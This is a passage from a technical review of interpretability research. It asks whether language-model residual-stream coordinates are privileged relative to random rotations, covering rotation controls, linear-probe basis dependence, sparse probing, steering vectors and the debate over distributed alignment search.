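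1. They ran sentences or words through the model and recorded one stream vector for each, averaged over its tokens.
2. For each target unit, they used part of the data to find the single axis that correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. They measured the correlation between the target unit and that axis on data they had held back, and averaged the results over all target units.
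4. They rotated the stream by a growing fraction of a random rotation and repeated the matching. They averaged the scores over ten such rotations.

A residual stream has hundreds or thousands of axes, so some will correlate with any target by chance. Testing on the held-back data catches most of these matches because they usually fail on new sentences.

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to learn the rotation with the highest score, which estimates the best score any set of perpendicular axes could reach. If the native axes were the best possible match, they would score the same as the learned ones.

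Each comparison between models paired Pythia-160M with another model. The brain data came from nine people who read the same 627 sentences in a scanner across two experiments. The linguistic properties included whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a phrase such as "caterpillars, and other gems" names the right category. The last two sets were people's ratings of how strongly words evoke each of six senses and of the words' emotional tone.

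| Target | Average advantage of native over random axes | Cases in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
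| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The average correlation between models was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for unrelated models. The advantage of the native basis therefore does not depend on a shared architecture.

The brain correlations were much lower, and they fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. They were low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, two recordings of one person reading the same sentences correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

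### How much a small gap supports

For the other models and both brain experiments, the statistical test gives a p-value of 0.0005. This is the smallest value possible with 12 cases, and it results whenever all 12 differences have the same sign, however small they are. The cases are also not independent, because every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M and four of the 12 models are different sizes of GPT-2.

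Even so, the native axes' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared for all eight targets at each of four depths, and was statistically significant in 28 of these 32 combinations. But in the second brain experiment, the advantage became marginal when de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations as matches. They attribute this to the largest GPT-2 model.

The gap is too small to imply much about any one coordinate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one variable predicts in another, so 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent and 0.25 to about 6 per cent. The best coordinate in one model therefore predicts little of the variance in a typical coordinate in another, and a random axis predicts nearly as much. The average could come from a few coordinates with close counterparts or from a slight tendency to match across all coordinates. Only the first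 would justify studying particular coordinates, and the average doesn't show which is the case.

Outlier dimensions could also create a gap without any difference in content. Suppose one of a stream's 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 20, and each of the others has a standard deviation of 1. The outlier's variance is 400, and the others' variances add up to 767. A random rotation spreads the outlier's variance over every axis, so on average it accounts for 34 per cent of each new axis's variance. The rotated axes would match most targets less well simply because they all contain the same large signal.

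De Varda and colleagues standardise each column of the data. This removes the problem if they do it before the rotation but not after, and they don't make the order clear. They found that massive activations can distort the result, and they excluded the first token of each text and some final tokens because including them inflated the gap.

Pythia's training history gives some evidence that outliers do not fully explain the native advantage. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The native advantage averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the last checkpoint (step 143,000). Most of the increase came after about step 30,000, whereas outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B multiplied much earlier, from about step 3,000. This evidence is only suggestive,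 because the models differ in size. A direct test would give every coordinate the same variance before rotating.

Training also concentrated information about the linguistic properties on fewer coordinates. De Varda and colleagues predicted each property from a weighted sum of coordinates (a linear readout) and calculated the kurtosis of the weights. In every model, the kurtosis was higher in the native basis than after random rotations, so more of the total weight was on a few coordinates. This evidence is only partly independent, because a coordinate that correlates strongly with a property will usually get a large weight. De Varda and colleagues suggest that such sparse readouts reduce interference between properties, but did not test this.

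### The distance to the best rotation

The learned rotations did far better than the native axes on the linguistic properties. Their average correlations ranged from 0.59 for category membership to 0.78 for grammaticality, and they beat the native axes in every model. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did almost as well as a separate rotation for each task.

These optima are high partly because of how the test works. Any direction can be an axis of some rotation, so the best rotation for a single property places an axis along the direction that best predicts it. The 16 tasks have only 23 target variables in total, and even the narrowest stream has room for 23 nearly perpendicular directions. The large gap therefore shows that the network represents these properties mostly in directions that don't lie along its coordinates. It doesn't show that some rotation would make *every* coordinate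 meaningful, and if the stream uses superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

For the brain, the native axes came closer to the optimum. When de Varda and colleagues included all the voxels that respond to language, the average correlation in the first experiment was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment, the corresponding values were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the value for the native axes was about a third of the way from the random value to the best one.

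*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared people's brains with convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. The native axes agreed between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. De Varda and colleagues note that the native axes in this work lie much closer to the optimum than those of language models.

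They suggest that language could explain the difference, because one hidden state has to support grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once. But the two sets of networks also differ in architecture. Units in convolutional networks usually pass through an elementwise function such as ReLU, whereas residual coordinates do not. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the two explanations.

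Vision transformers are another useful comparison because no elementwise function acts on the outputs of their blocks. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used the activations of several image models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs. They ranked the coordinates by their weight in the prediction, kept only the top few and refitted it. The prediction stays accurate if a few coordinates carry most of the relevant information. They repeated this after random rotations and in the basis of principal components.

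In some vision transformers, small groups of native coordinates predicted the brain responses as well as the same number of principal components did, and better than random axes did. Among models with the same architecture, this effect was stronger in those trained to match images with captions, or trained without labels, than in those trained to classify labelled images. Coordinates can therefore specialise without an elementwise function, at least in these few models and for this one person.

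### Why hard tasks should align neurons

Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical reason for neurons to match across networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They compare two networks, A and B, at the point in a layer just before the elementwise function. Let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the activations there for an input x. The networks are *weakly aligned* at that layer if

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

for every input in the task, where the matrix T and the vector a are fixed and different activations of A never map to the same point. They are *strongly aligned* if each coordinate of B is simply a coordinate of A, possibly rescaled. A rotation is enough for weak alignment but not for strong alignment.

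The main theorem is that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every axis the task uses. With ReLU, a task uses an axis if that coordinate takes both positive and negative values on the task's inputs and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight.

The proof relies on the kink in ReLU, whose slope changes from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Suppose A has two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂. The activations in A's next layer have kinks along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. Suppose B has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, so that its neurons receive (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The activations in B's next layer have kinks along z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. Multiplying the next layer's activations by a matrix and adding a constant cannot move a kink from one line to another. Two networks therefore cannot be weakly aligned in the next layer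 unless their neurons have the same axes.

In this theory, a task is hard if a layer needs many used axes to solve it. Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of them must match neurons in B. If a task needs 300 axes, at least 75 per cent of the neurons in a layer of 400 must match, compared with at least 10 per cent in a layer of 3,000.

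The guarantee is therefore weak for networks much wider than their task requires. This may be why Brown and colleagues found such imperfect matches between image classifiers, even though the classifiers' neurons had an elementwise function. Real networks are also never exactly weakly aligned, but Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorem to approximate alignment. They prove that for networks with no unnecessary neurons, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at the earlier layers.

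An experiment with image classifiers suggests that some axes are also better for a task than others. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks while rewarding them for matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. Networks rewarded for matching were more accurate, whichever layer the reward applied to, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. But the alignment score reflected the overall geometry of the activations as well as the individual neurons. The reward could therefore also have led networks to copy a good solution, or pushed them away from good solutions altogether.

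The theorem does not apply to residual coordinates because its proof requires an elementwise function at the coordinates it aligns. The stream does feed into neurons that have kinks. A neuron with input weights w and bias b has its kink where wᵀx + b = 0, a boundary perpendicular to w. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match, w and the boundary rotate together. The kinks therefore identify the directions that neurons respond to, not the axes of the stream.

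De Varda and colleagues suggest that residual coordinates could get their tuning from neurons. Each MLP block adds a combination of its neurons' outputs to every coordinate. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same things as they do, and if those neurons recur in another model, the coordinate may recur too. Adam could favour such sparse connections by scaling the update of each output weight separately. Nobody has yet tested whether the best-matched coordinates are the ones that get most of their input from a few neurons.

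### Do separately trained models differ by a random rotation?

McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) seems to contradict de Varda and colleagues. McCann argues that transformers with the same architecture but different training seeds learn the same representation in randomly rotated coordinates. The main evidence comes from nine Pythia-70M models, whose residual streams have 512 coordinates.

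McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on one model and then applied it to the other models. Its encoder describes each activation vector by a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from those entries. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average vector, and a negative score is worse than that. The average scores at different points in the stream ranged from −2.11 to 0.75.

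Next, McCann ran the same text through two models and found the orthogonal matrix R that brought their activations closest together. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. This fits the work of Theus and colleagues, who could average separately trained transformers after aligning each stream with a single orthogonal matrix.

#### Is the rotation random?

To argue that R is random, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For any orthogonal matrix with n rows, this distance satisfies

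‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. In a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle in the complex plane, were also statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations.

Neither result rules out privileged axes, because both could occur if two models had identical coordinates in a different order. A random reordering leaves only one coordinate in place on average, so its distance from the identity would be about √1,022, or 31.97. Its eigenvalues could look random too. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last one to the front, has eigenvalues spaced evenly around the unit circle.

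A more relevant test compares R with the closest reordering of the coordinates, which was at a distance of 29.6. By the same formula, the matched entries of R averaged about 0.144. Most entries of a random rotation of this size are much smaller, but the largest in each row averages about 0.135, or about 0.144 in absolute value. This rules out even an approximate match between individual coordinates.

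This finding does not rule out the small effect that de Varda and colleagues found, an increase in correlation of 0.009 to 0.017 for pairs of Pythia models. If the average matched entry rose by 0.01, the distance would change by only about 0.17. Detecting this would require running the same matching procedure on random rotations and comparing the results precisely. The two findings are therefore compatible. The coordinates of separately trained models are almost randomly oriented relative to each other, with a slight but consistent tendency to line up.

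Within a single training run, by contrast, coordinates are partly preserved. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run, R was only 16.81 from the identity matrix at the layer McCann examined, so its diagonal entries averaged about 0.72. A description of a coordinate may therefore partly hold for a later checkpoint of the same run but be useless for a model trained from another seed.

#### Is a rotation enough?

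McCann's reconstruction scores also overstate the evidence that the models match up to a rotation. In a smaller transformer, trained to check brackets, an autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a high score requires little more than the right overall distribution. A stricter test is whether each dictionary entry responds to the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between these responses rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so much of the difference remained.

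Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on different models had very similar decoder directions, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If the models' features differed by a random rotation, these cosines should be much lower, since even the best match among 4,096 random directions in this space has a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann attributes the mismatch between encoders and decoders to the rotation, but a rotation would turn the decoder directions too. The decoders may be similar because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little in training.

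### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes a much stronger claim for the native basis. It argues that the sign of each residual coordinate carries content and its size carries confidence. If so, concepts can be read from the residual stream without a learned rotation. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) revises and extends this work.

The method runs each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and keeps only the signs of its coordinates. For a concept such as "animal", it takes 50 example tokens. Let p be the share of the examples for which a given coordinate is positive, and q the share for the whole vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

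(1 + |p − q|)/2.

The method keeps coordinates that score at least 0.75 and records the sign that the examples usually have on each one. It then rates any other token by the share of these coordinates on which the token has the usual sign. Nalagatla and colleagues tested 175 concepts in four language models. On average, a token that belonged to a concept rated higher than one that did not in more than 99.8 per cent of comparisons.

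#### Random axes preserve angles too

These results do not yet show that the native coordinates are special, because signs along random directions also contain a great deal of information. Take two vectors x and y at an angle θ, and a random direction r. Only the part of r in the plane of x and y affects the signs of rᵀx and rᵀy, and this part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The signs differ exactly when the line perpendicular to it passes between x and y, which happens with probability θ/π. So

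P(same sign) = 1 − θ/π.

Two perpendicular vectors have components of the same sign along half of all random directions, and two vectors at 60 degrees do along two-thirds. The same probabilities hold for each axis of a randomly rotated basis, because each axis is a random direction. With 2,560 axes, the width of two of the models, the share of matching signs is typically within about one percentage point of the probability for that angle. The signs alone are therefore enough to estimate the angle between two vectors to within about 2 degrees in almost any basis. If tokens for the same concept have similar vectors, their signs will agree unusually often in nearly all of these bases.

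The same reasoning applies to predictions. Nalagatla and colleagues replaced each value in the final stream vector with +1 or −1. The token that the intact model ranked first, in most prompts, remained among the top five, with a success rate of 56 to 94 per cent depending on the model. If h is the original vector, the cosine of the angle between h and its vector of signs is

‖h‖₁ / (√n ‖h‖₂),

the L1 norm divided by √n times the L2 norm. After a random rotation, the coordinates of h are roughly Gaussian, and this ratio is about √(2/π), or 0.80. The vector of signs therefore stays close to the original in a random basis. It may be even closer there than in the native basis, because a few very large coordinates make the ratio smaller.

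Nalagatla and colleagues also found that the signs of the 800 largest coordinates predicted the next token at least as well as all the signs did. One would also expect this in a random basis, because for a Gaussian vector with 2,560 coordinates, keeping only those 800 signs raises the cosine with the original vector from 0.80 to about 0.86.

#### What the controls test

The controls for these results do not change the basis. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced the prediction accuracy to zero, but this would turn the vector in an unrelated direction in any basis. Replacing the 50 examples with random tokens gave much lower scores, which shows that the concepts are real groups of similar vectors but does not show that they line up with the native axes.

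Nalagatla also compared the signs with a trained linear probe. The probe scored only slightly higher, and the signs of its weights matched the expected signs of the coordinates in 99.9 per cent of cases. *Bag of Dims* concludes that the probe learned to use the native axes. But a weighted sum over many coordinates is a projection onto one direction, which generally doesn't lie along any of the axes. A probe trained on rotated coordinates would also tend to give a positive weight to any coordinate that is usually higher for the concept.

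The signs of different coordinates were almost independent, with less than 0.006 bits of mutual information per pair on average. This measure is not very sensitive to correlation. For two Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, a correlation of 0.14 produces only about 0.006 bits. Many small correlations can also add up across thousands of coordinates.

Interventions show that the sign patterns affect the model's output. Reversing the signs that the method selected for a concept lowered the scores of the corresponding output tokens, while reversing random coordinates or those selected for another concept did not. The effect required reversing roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. Reversing that many of a concept's signs moves the activation vector away from the concept, and one could make a similar change with coordinates selected in a rotated basis.

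A rotation control would repeat the tests with new coordinates selected for each concept from the rotated vectors. The native basis is most likely to have an advantage in the scores of single coordinates. A coordinate that is positive for half the vocabulary cannot score above 0.75, even if all 50 examples agree. The best coordinate for each concept scored about 0.87 on average, which requires a coordinate to have the same sign for at least 74 per cent of the vocabulary. A rotation would change which axes are unbalanced in this way, and by how much.

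The combined rating could still be nearly as accurate after the rotation, because it uses many coordinates. The results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that single original coordinates have a modest advantage over rotated axes, since they tracked all five sets of linguistic properties slightly better.

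## When does a linear probe depend on the choice of basis?

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For an activation vector x, the usual version estimates the probability that the property is present as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀx − b)).

Training chooses the weights w and the bias b that best fit a set of labelled examples. A probe can use any direction in activation space, but how the researcher limits the size or number of the weights and prepares the activations determines whether the probe depends on the native basis.

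### How the penalty matters

Suppose we replace every activation vector x with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The weighted sum does not change:

((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)ᵀAx = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = wᵀx.

When an invertible map, such as a rotation, is applied to the activations, every probe on the old activations has a counterpart on the new ones that makes the same predictions. If training only minimises the prediction error and there is a single best probe, its counterpart is the best probe on the new activations, so the map doesn't change the predictions.

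Often there is no single best probe. With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred examples, some weighted sum will usually separate the two classes perfectly, and making its weights larger always improves the fit slightly. Researchers therefore penalize large weights.

An L2 or *ridge* penalty adds α(w₁² + … + wₙ²) to the error, where α sets its strength. For an orthogonal matrix Q, (Qᵀ)⁻¹ is Q, so the counterpart of w is Qw, which has the same length. Neither the error nor the penalty changes, so the trained probe rotates with the activations and its predictions stay the same. Stretching the space changes the result. If one coordinate doubles, the weight that gives the same predictions halves, and the penalty on that weight falls to a quarter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states that the L2 penalty leaves the probe equivariant only under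 isometries, the maps that preserve distances.

An L1 penalty adds α(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) instead, and this sum does depend on the axes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a weight vector of length 1 that uses a single neuron has an L1 norm of 1. After a random rotation, it has 4,096 non-zero entries with an average absolute value of about 0.0125, and its L1 norm is about √(2 × 4,096/π), or 51. If the activations are rotated in the same way, the predictions don't change, but the penalty is about 51 times as large, so training will generally produce a different probe. The largest L1 norm a vector of length 1 can have in this space is 64, so the penalty for a random direction is typically about 80% of the maximum.

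A probe limited to a few neurons depends even more directly on the axes. If one neuron carries the whole signal, a one-neuron probe can find it, but after a random rotation each coordinate contains at most a small part of the signal.

### Standardising makes a ridge probe depend on the axes

Before fitting a probe, researchers often *standardise* each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, an L2 penalty favours coordinates with large values, which need only small weights. Raw activations can also cause a probe to fail outright. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, fitted L2 probes to uncentred activations from Gemma 2 9B and got 50 per cent accuracy on 25 of 27 concepts. They think the scaling of the activations probably caused the failures.

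But standardising uses the standard deviations along one particular set of axes. Take two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ with a standard deviation of 10 and x₂ with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that only x₂ predicts the label. In the native basis, standardising divides x₁ by 10 and leaves x₂'s scale unchanged. A probe that computes cx₂ then needs a weight of c, which gives an L2 penalty of c² (for α = 1).

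If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees before standardising, both new coordinates have a variance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. Standardising then divides both by about 7.1, so the probe needs weights 7.1 times as large to compute the same cx₂, and the penalty rises to 50.5c². This much larger penalty pushes the ridge probe to rely less on the informative direction, although the rotation removed no information.

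This matters most in a residual stream with outlier dimensions. The safe order for a rotation control, as for the matching test of de Varda and colleagues, is to standardise before rotating and not again afterwards.

One alternative is *whitening*, which multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. Applying an invertible linear map before whitening only rotates the whitened vectors, so a ridge probe trained on them makes the same predictions with or without the map. But whitening also amplifies directions that are almost entirely noise.

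The choice of optimizer rarely matters, because a ridge probe has a single best solution and any optimizer that runs for long enough will reach it. But if a researcher stops Adam early, the result can depend on the basis.

### What a preference for the axes can gain

A probe that depends on the native basis can have a great advantage over one that does not when the signal lies along the axes, as Ng (2004) proves in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*.

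Ng calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. If the algorithm is randomised, the probability distribution of its predictions must stay the same. Ridge-penalised logistic regression, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from Gaussian starting weights are all rotationally invariant. L1-penalised logistic regression and decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time are not.

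The theorem covers every rotationally invariant algorithm that takes inputs with n coordinates. For each such algorithm and any ε below 1/8, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a threshold, yet the algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε to reliably reach an error rate of ε. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples sufficient for learning grows only logarithmically with n if few coordinates matter and their weights are not too large. Doubling n therefore doubles the lower bound for the invariant algorithm but adds only a fixed amount to the upper bound for the L1 probe.

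A rotation-invariant algorithm must treat a signal along the first axis like a signal in any other direction, so it has to find one direction among all those in an n-dimensional space. An algorithm that assumes the signal lies on an axis only has to identify which axis, which takes 12 yes-or-no answers for 4,096 coordinates.

Ng also compared the two penalties on artificial data with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 coordinates, only one of which was relevant. The L1 classifier's error stayed low as the number of irrelevant coordinates grew, while the L2 classifier's error quickly approached 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The L1 classifier also did better when three coordinates were relevant, and when each coordinate was half as relevant as the one before it.

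The native basis helps an L1 probe only if the signal lies along its axes. Randomly rotating Ng's data would not change the L2 classifier's error, but it would spread the signal over every coordinate and probably remove the L1 classifier's advantage. To test a trained network, one can fit both kinds of probe to its activations before and after a random rotation. If only the L1 probe gets worse, the property is at least partly aligned with the native axes.

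The theorem describes a worst case, so a ridge probe on 4,096 coordinates may not need thousands of examples. Ng points out that support vector machines work well in very high dimensions when the gap between the classes is large relative to the overall spread of the data. A property that the network represents strongly may satisfy this condition.

### Probes that use only a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used the preference for axes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to look for neurons that represent particular properties. They trained *k-sparse probes*, which can use at most k neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes covered more than 100 properties, including grammatical categories, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text.

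A layer has too many sets of k neurons to test them all, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated. They evaluated each probe by its F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most examples of the property and raises few false alarms.

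#### Neurons compared with random axes

One experiment tested whether the neuron axes mattered by multiplying the activations by a random Gaussian matrix and fitting one-coordinate probes to the results. The probes had to distinguish 21 compound terms, such as "social security", from word pairs that contained only one of a term's two words. The 50 best neurons in a layer had higher F1 scores than the 50 best random axes. Probes with more coordinates also generally had a lower loss in the neuron basis than in the random one.

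Multiplying by a Gaussian matrix makes each new coordinate a projection onto a random direction, so for one-coordinate probes the comparison is practically a rotation control, even though the matrix is not a rotation. For larger k, the match is less exact because the new axes are not quite perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues think the experiment understates the advantage of neurons, because the task was easy and probes on random axes could use other differences between the contexts.

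#### A predictive neuron may respond to other things

In the test, many neurons separated a compound term almost perfectly from the alternatives, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Superposition predicts this pattern, in which each term is represented by a sparse combination of neurons that also respond to other things.

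Other neurons seemed to have a single role. One responded to French text. Setting such a neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8 per cent and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent.

A probe's score also depends on which negative examples the researcher includes. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score. If a probe needs several neurons to predict a property, that does not prove the property is in superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "footballer", and a probe would then need all three to predict the combination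 well.

Some properties had no sparse representation. Probes for false statements did poorly with few neurons and kept improving until they used about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even these probes detected surprising completions rather than falsehood.

A probe can show that a neuron predicts a property, but not that the model uses it. Removing single neurons that predicted facts about people had very little effect on the model's answers about those people. Arora and colleagues later provided causal evidence for some neurons through their work on grammatical circuits. De Varda and colleagues extended the study of sparsity to the residual stream and found that the weights of linear readouts were more concentrated in the native basis than after rotation.

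### Steering vectors and probe weights transform differently

Labels can also give a direction without training. The *difference of means* is the average activation for examples with a property minus the average for examples without it. Researchers often use it as a *steering vector*, which they add to the activations to make the model behave as if the property were present.

If an invertible matrix A changes every activation x to Ax, the difference of means v becomes Av. Steering with v does not depend on the basis, or even on lengths and angles, because Ax + Av = A(x + v). But a probe's weights w become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which equals Aw for every w only if A is orthogonal.

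For example, let the steering vector v and the probe weights w both be (1, 1), and let A double the first coordinate. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe weights become (0.5, 1). Their inner product is still 2, so adding the steering vector changes the probe's score by the same amount as before. But the two vectors, which were identical, are now 37 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probe weights into steering vectors is consistent with every invertible map, except the one that turns everything into zero. Using the same list of numbers for both is a rule that is consistent with rotations.

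The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only where the network's symmetries preserve angles. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the architecture allows only rotations and overall rescaling, so the cosine is the same in every equivalent version of the network. For the queries and keys of an attention head without rotary embeddings, it allows any invertible linear map, so the cosine is arbitrary.

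One analysis can combine steps that need different assumptions. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues on a "refusal direction", which controls whether a language model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means and used it in two ways. They added it to the activations, which uses its length as well as its direction. They also removed it from the activations, which uses only its direction but relies on right angles, because it keeps the component perpendicular to that direction. Rotations affect neither step, but other invertible maps can affect the removal, though not the addition.

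### Searching over all rotations

In an *interchange intervention*, or activation patch, a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes as expected, the replaced activations seem to carry the relevant information. Replacing single neurons finds only information that lies along the native axes.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) removes this restriction by learning the axes. It uses gradient descent to train an orthogonal matrix R, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes. It rotates the activations by R, swaps a fixed number of the new coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. Training maximises the *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the model outputs the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap.

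With a single direction v of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

x_B + (vᵀx_A − vᵀx_B)v.

If we rotate the activations by Q, the search can learn RQᵀ instead of R and make the same swaps, so the best achievable score is the same in every rotated basis. The search may still find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

#### A direction can work for the wrong reason

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda use the small linear network from the first section to demonstrate the problem. Its hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the third unit carries the signal to the output.

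The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. If we patch along v from the input 5 into the input 1, the hidden vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the input. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch transferred part of it to the second unit, which is otherwise inactive.

In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block's output matrix W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream coordinates, so the neuron activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the block's output. DAS can combine one of these disconnected directions with a direction that is normally dormant.

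The researchers tested this on sentences that mention two people and then one of them again. For example, GPT-2 should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to this task. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, then removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the relevant later computation. In the table, a drop above 100 per cent means that the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

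| What the patch replaces | Drop in the model's preference for the correct name | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in this stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
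| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so these directions can exist even if the block has learned nothing about the task. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which all the information at a token position must pass through, and confirming the results with other experiments.

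#### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later weights cancel, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third unit's direction carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

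This counterexample depends on whether the vector is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. The removal leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. They expect that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their objection, but it weakens it. The output depends only on the component of the hidden vector along (0, 2, 1), so a patch along that direction at full length gives exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the correct one only 20. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, but that does not explain away the difference between the MLP and the stream in GPT-2.

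Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, because it is too low to be a convincing false discovery. The other measure can reach about 50 per cent without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues defend it by arguing that several components may share a task, so three such shifts together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other fact, and that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

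The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70 per cent accuracy in the stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP activations. The groups still disagree about whether a direction counts as a discovery if it can control the output but normally does not.

In the small network, the answer depends on the basis. The rotated version in the first section has (1, 1, 0)/√2 as its first axis, and the unit on that axis carries the whole signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a similar change of basis in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which they say would describe the model poorly because its components have different functions. Their argument therefore relies on the boundaries between components, not on the neuron axes.

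### When angles are arbitrary too

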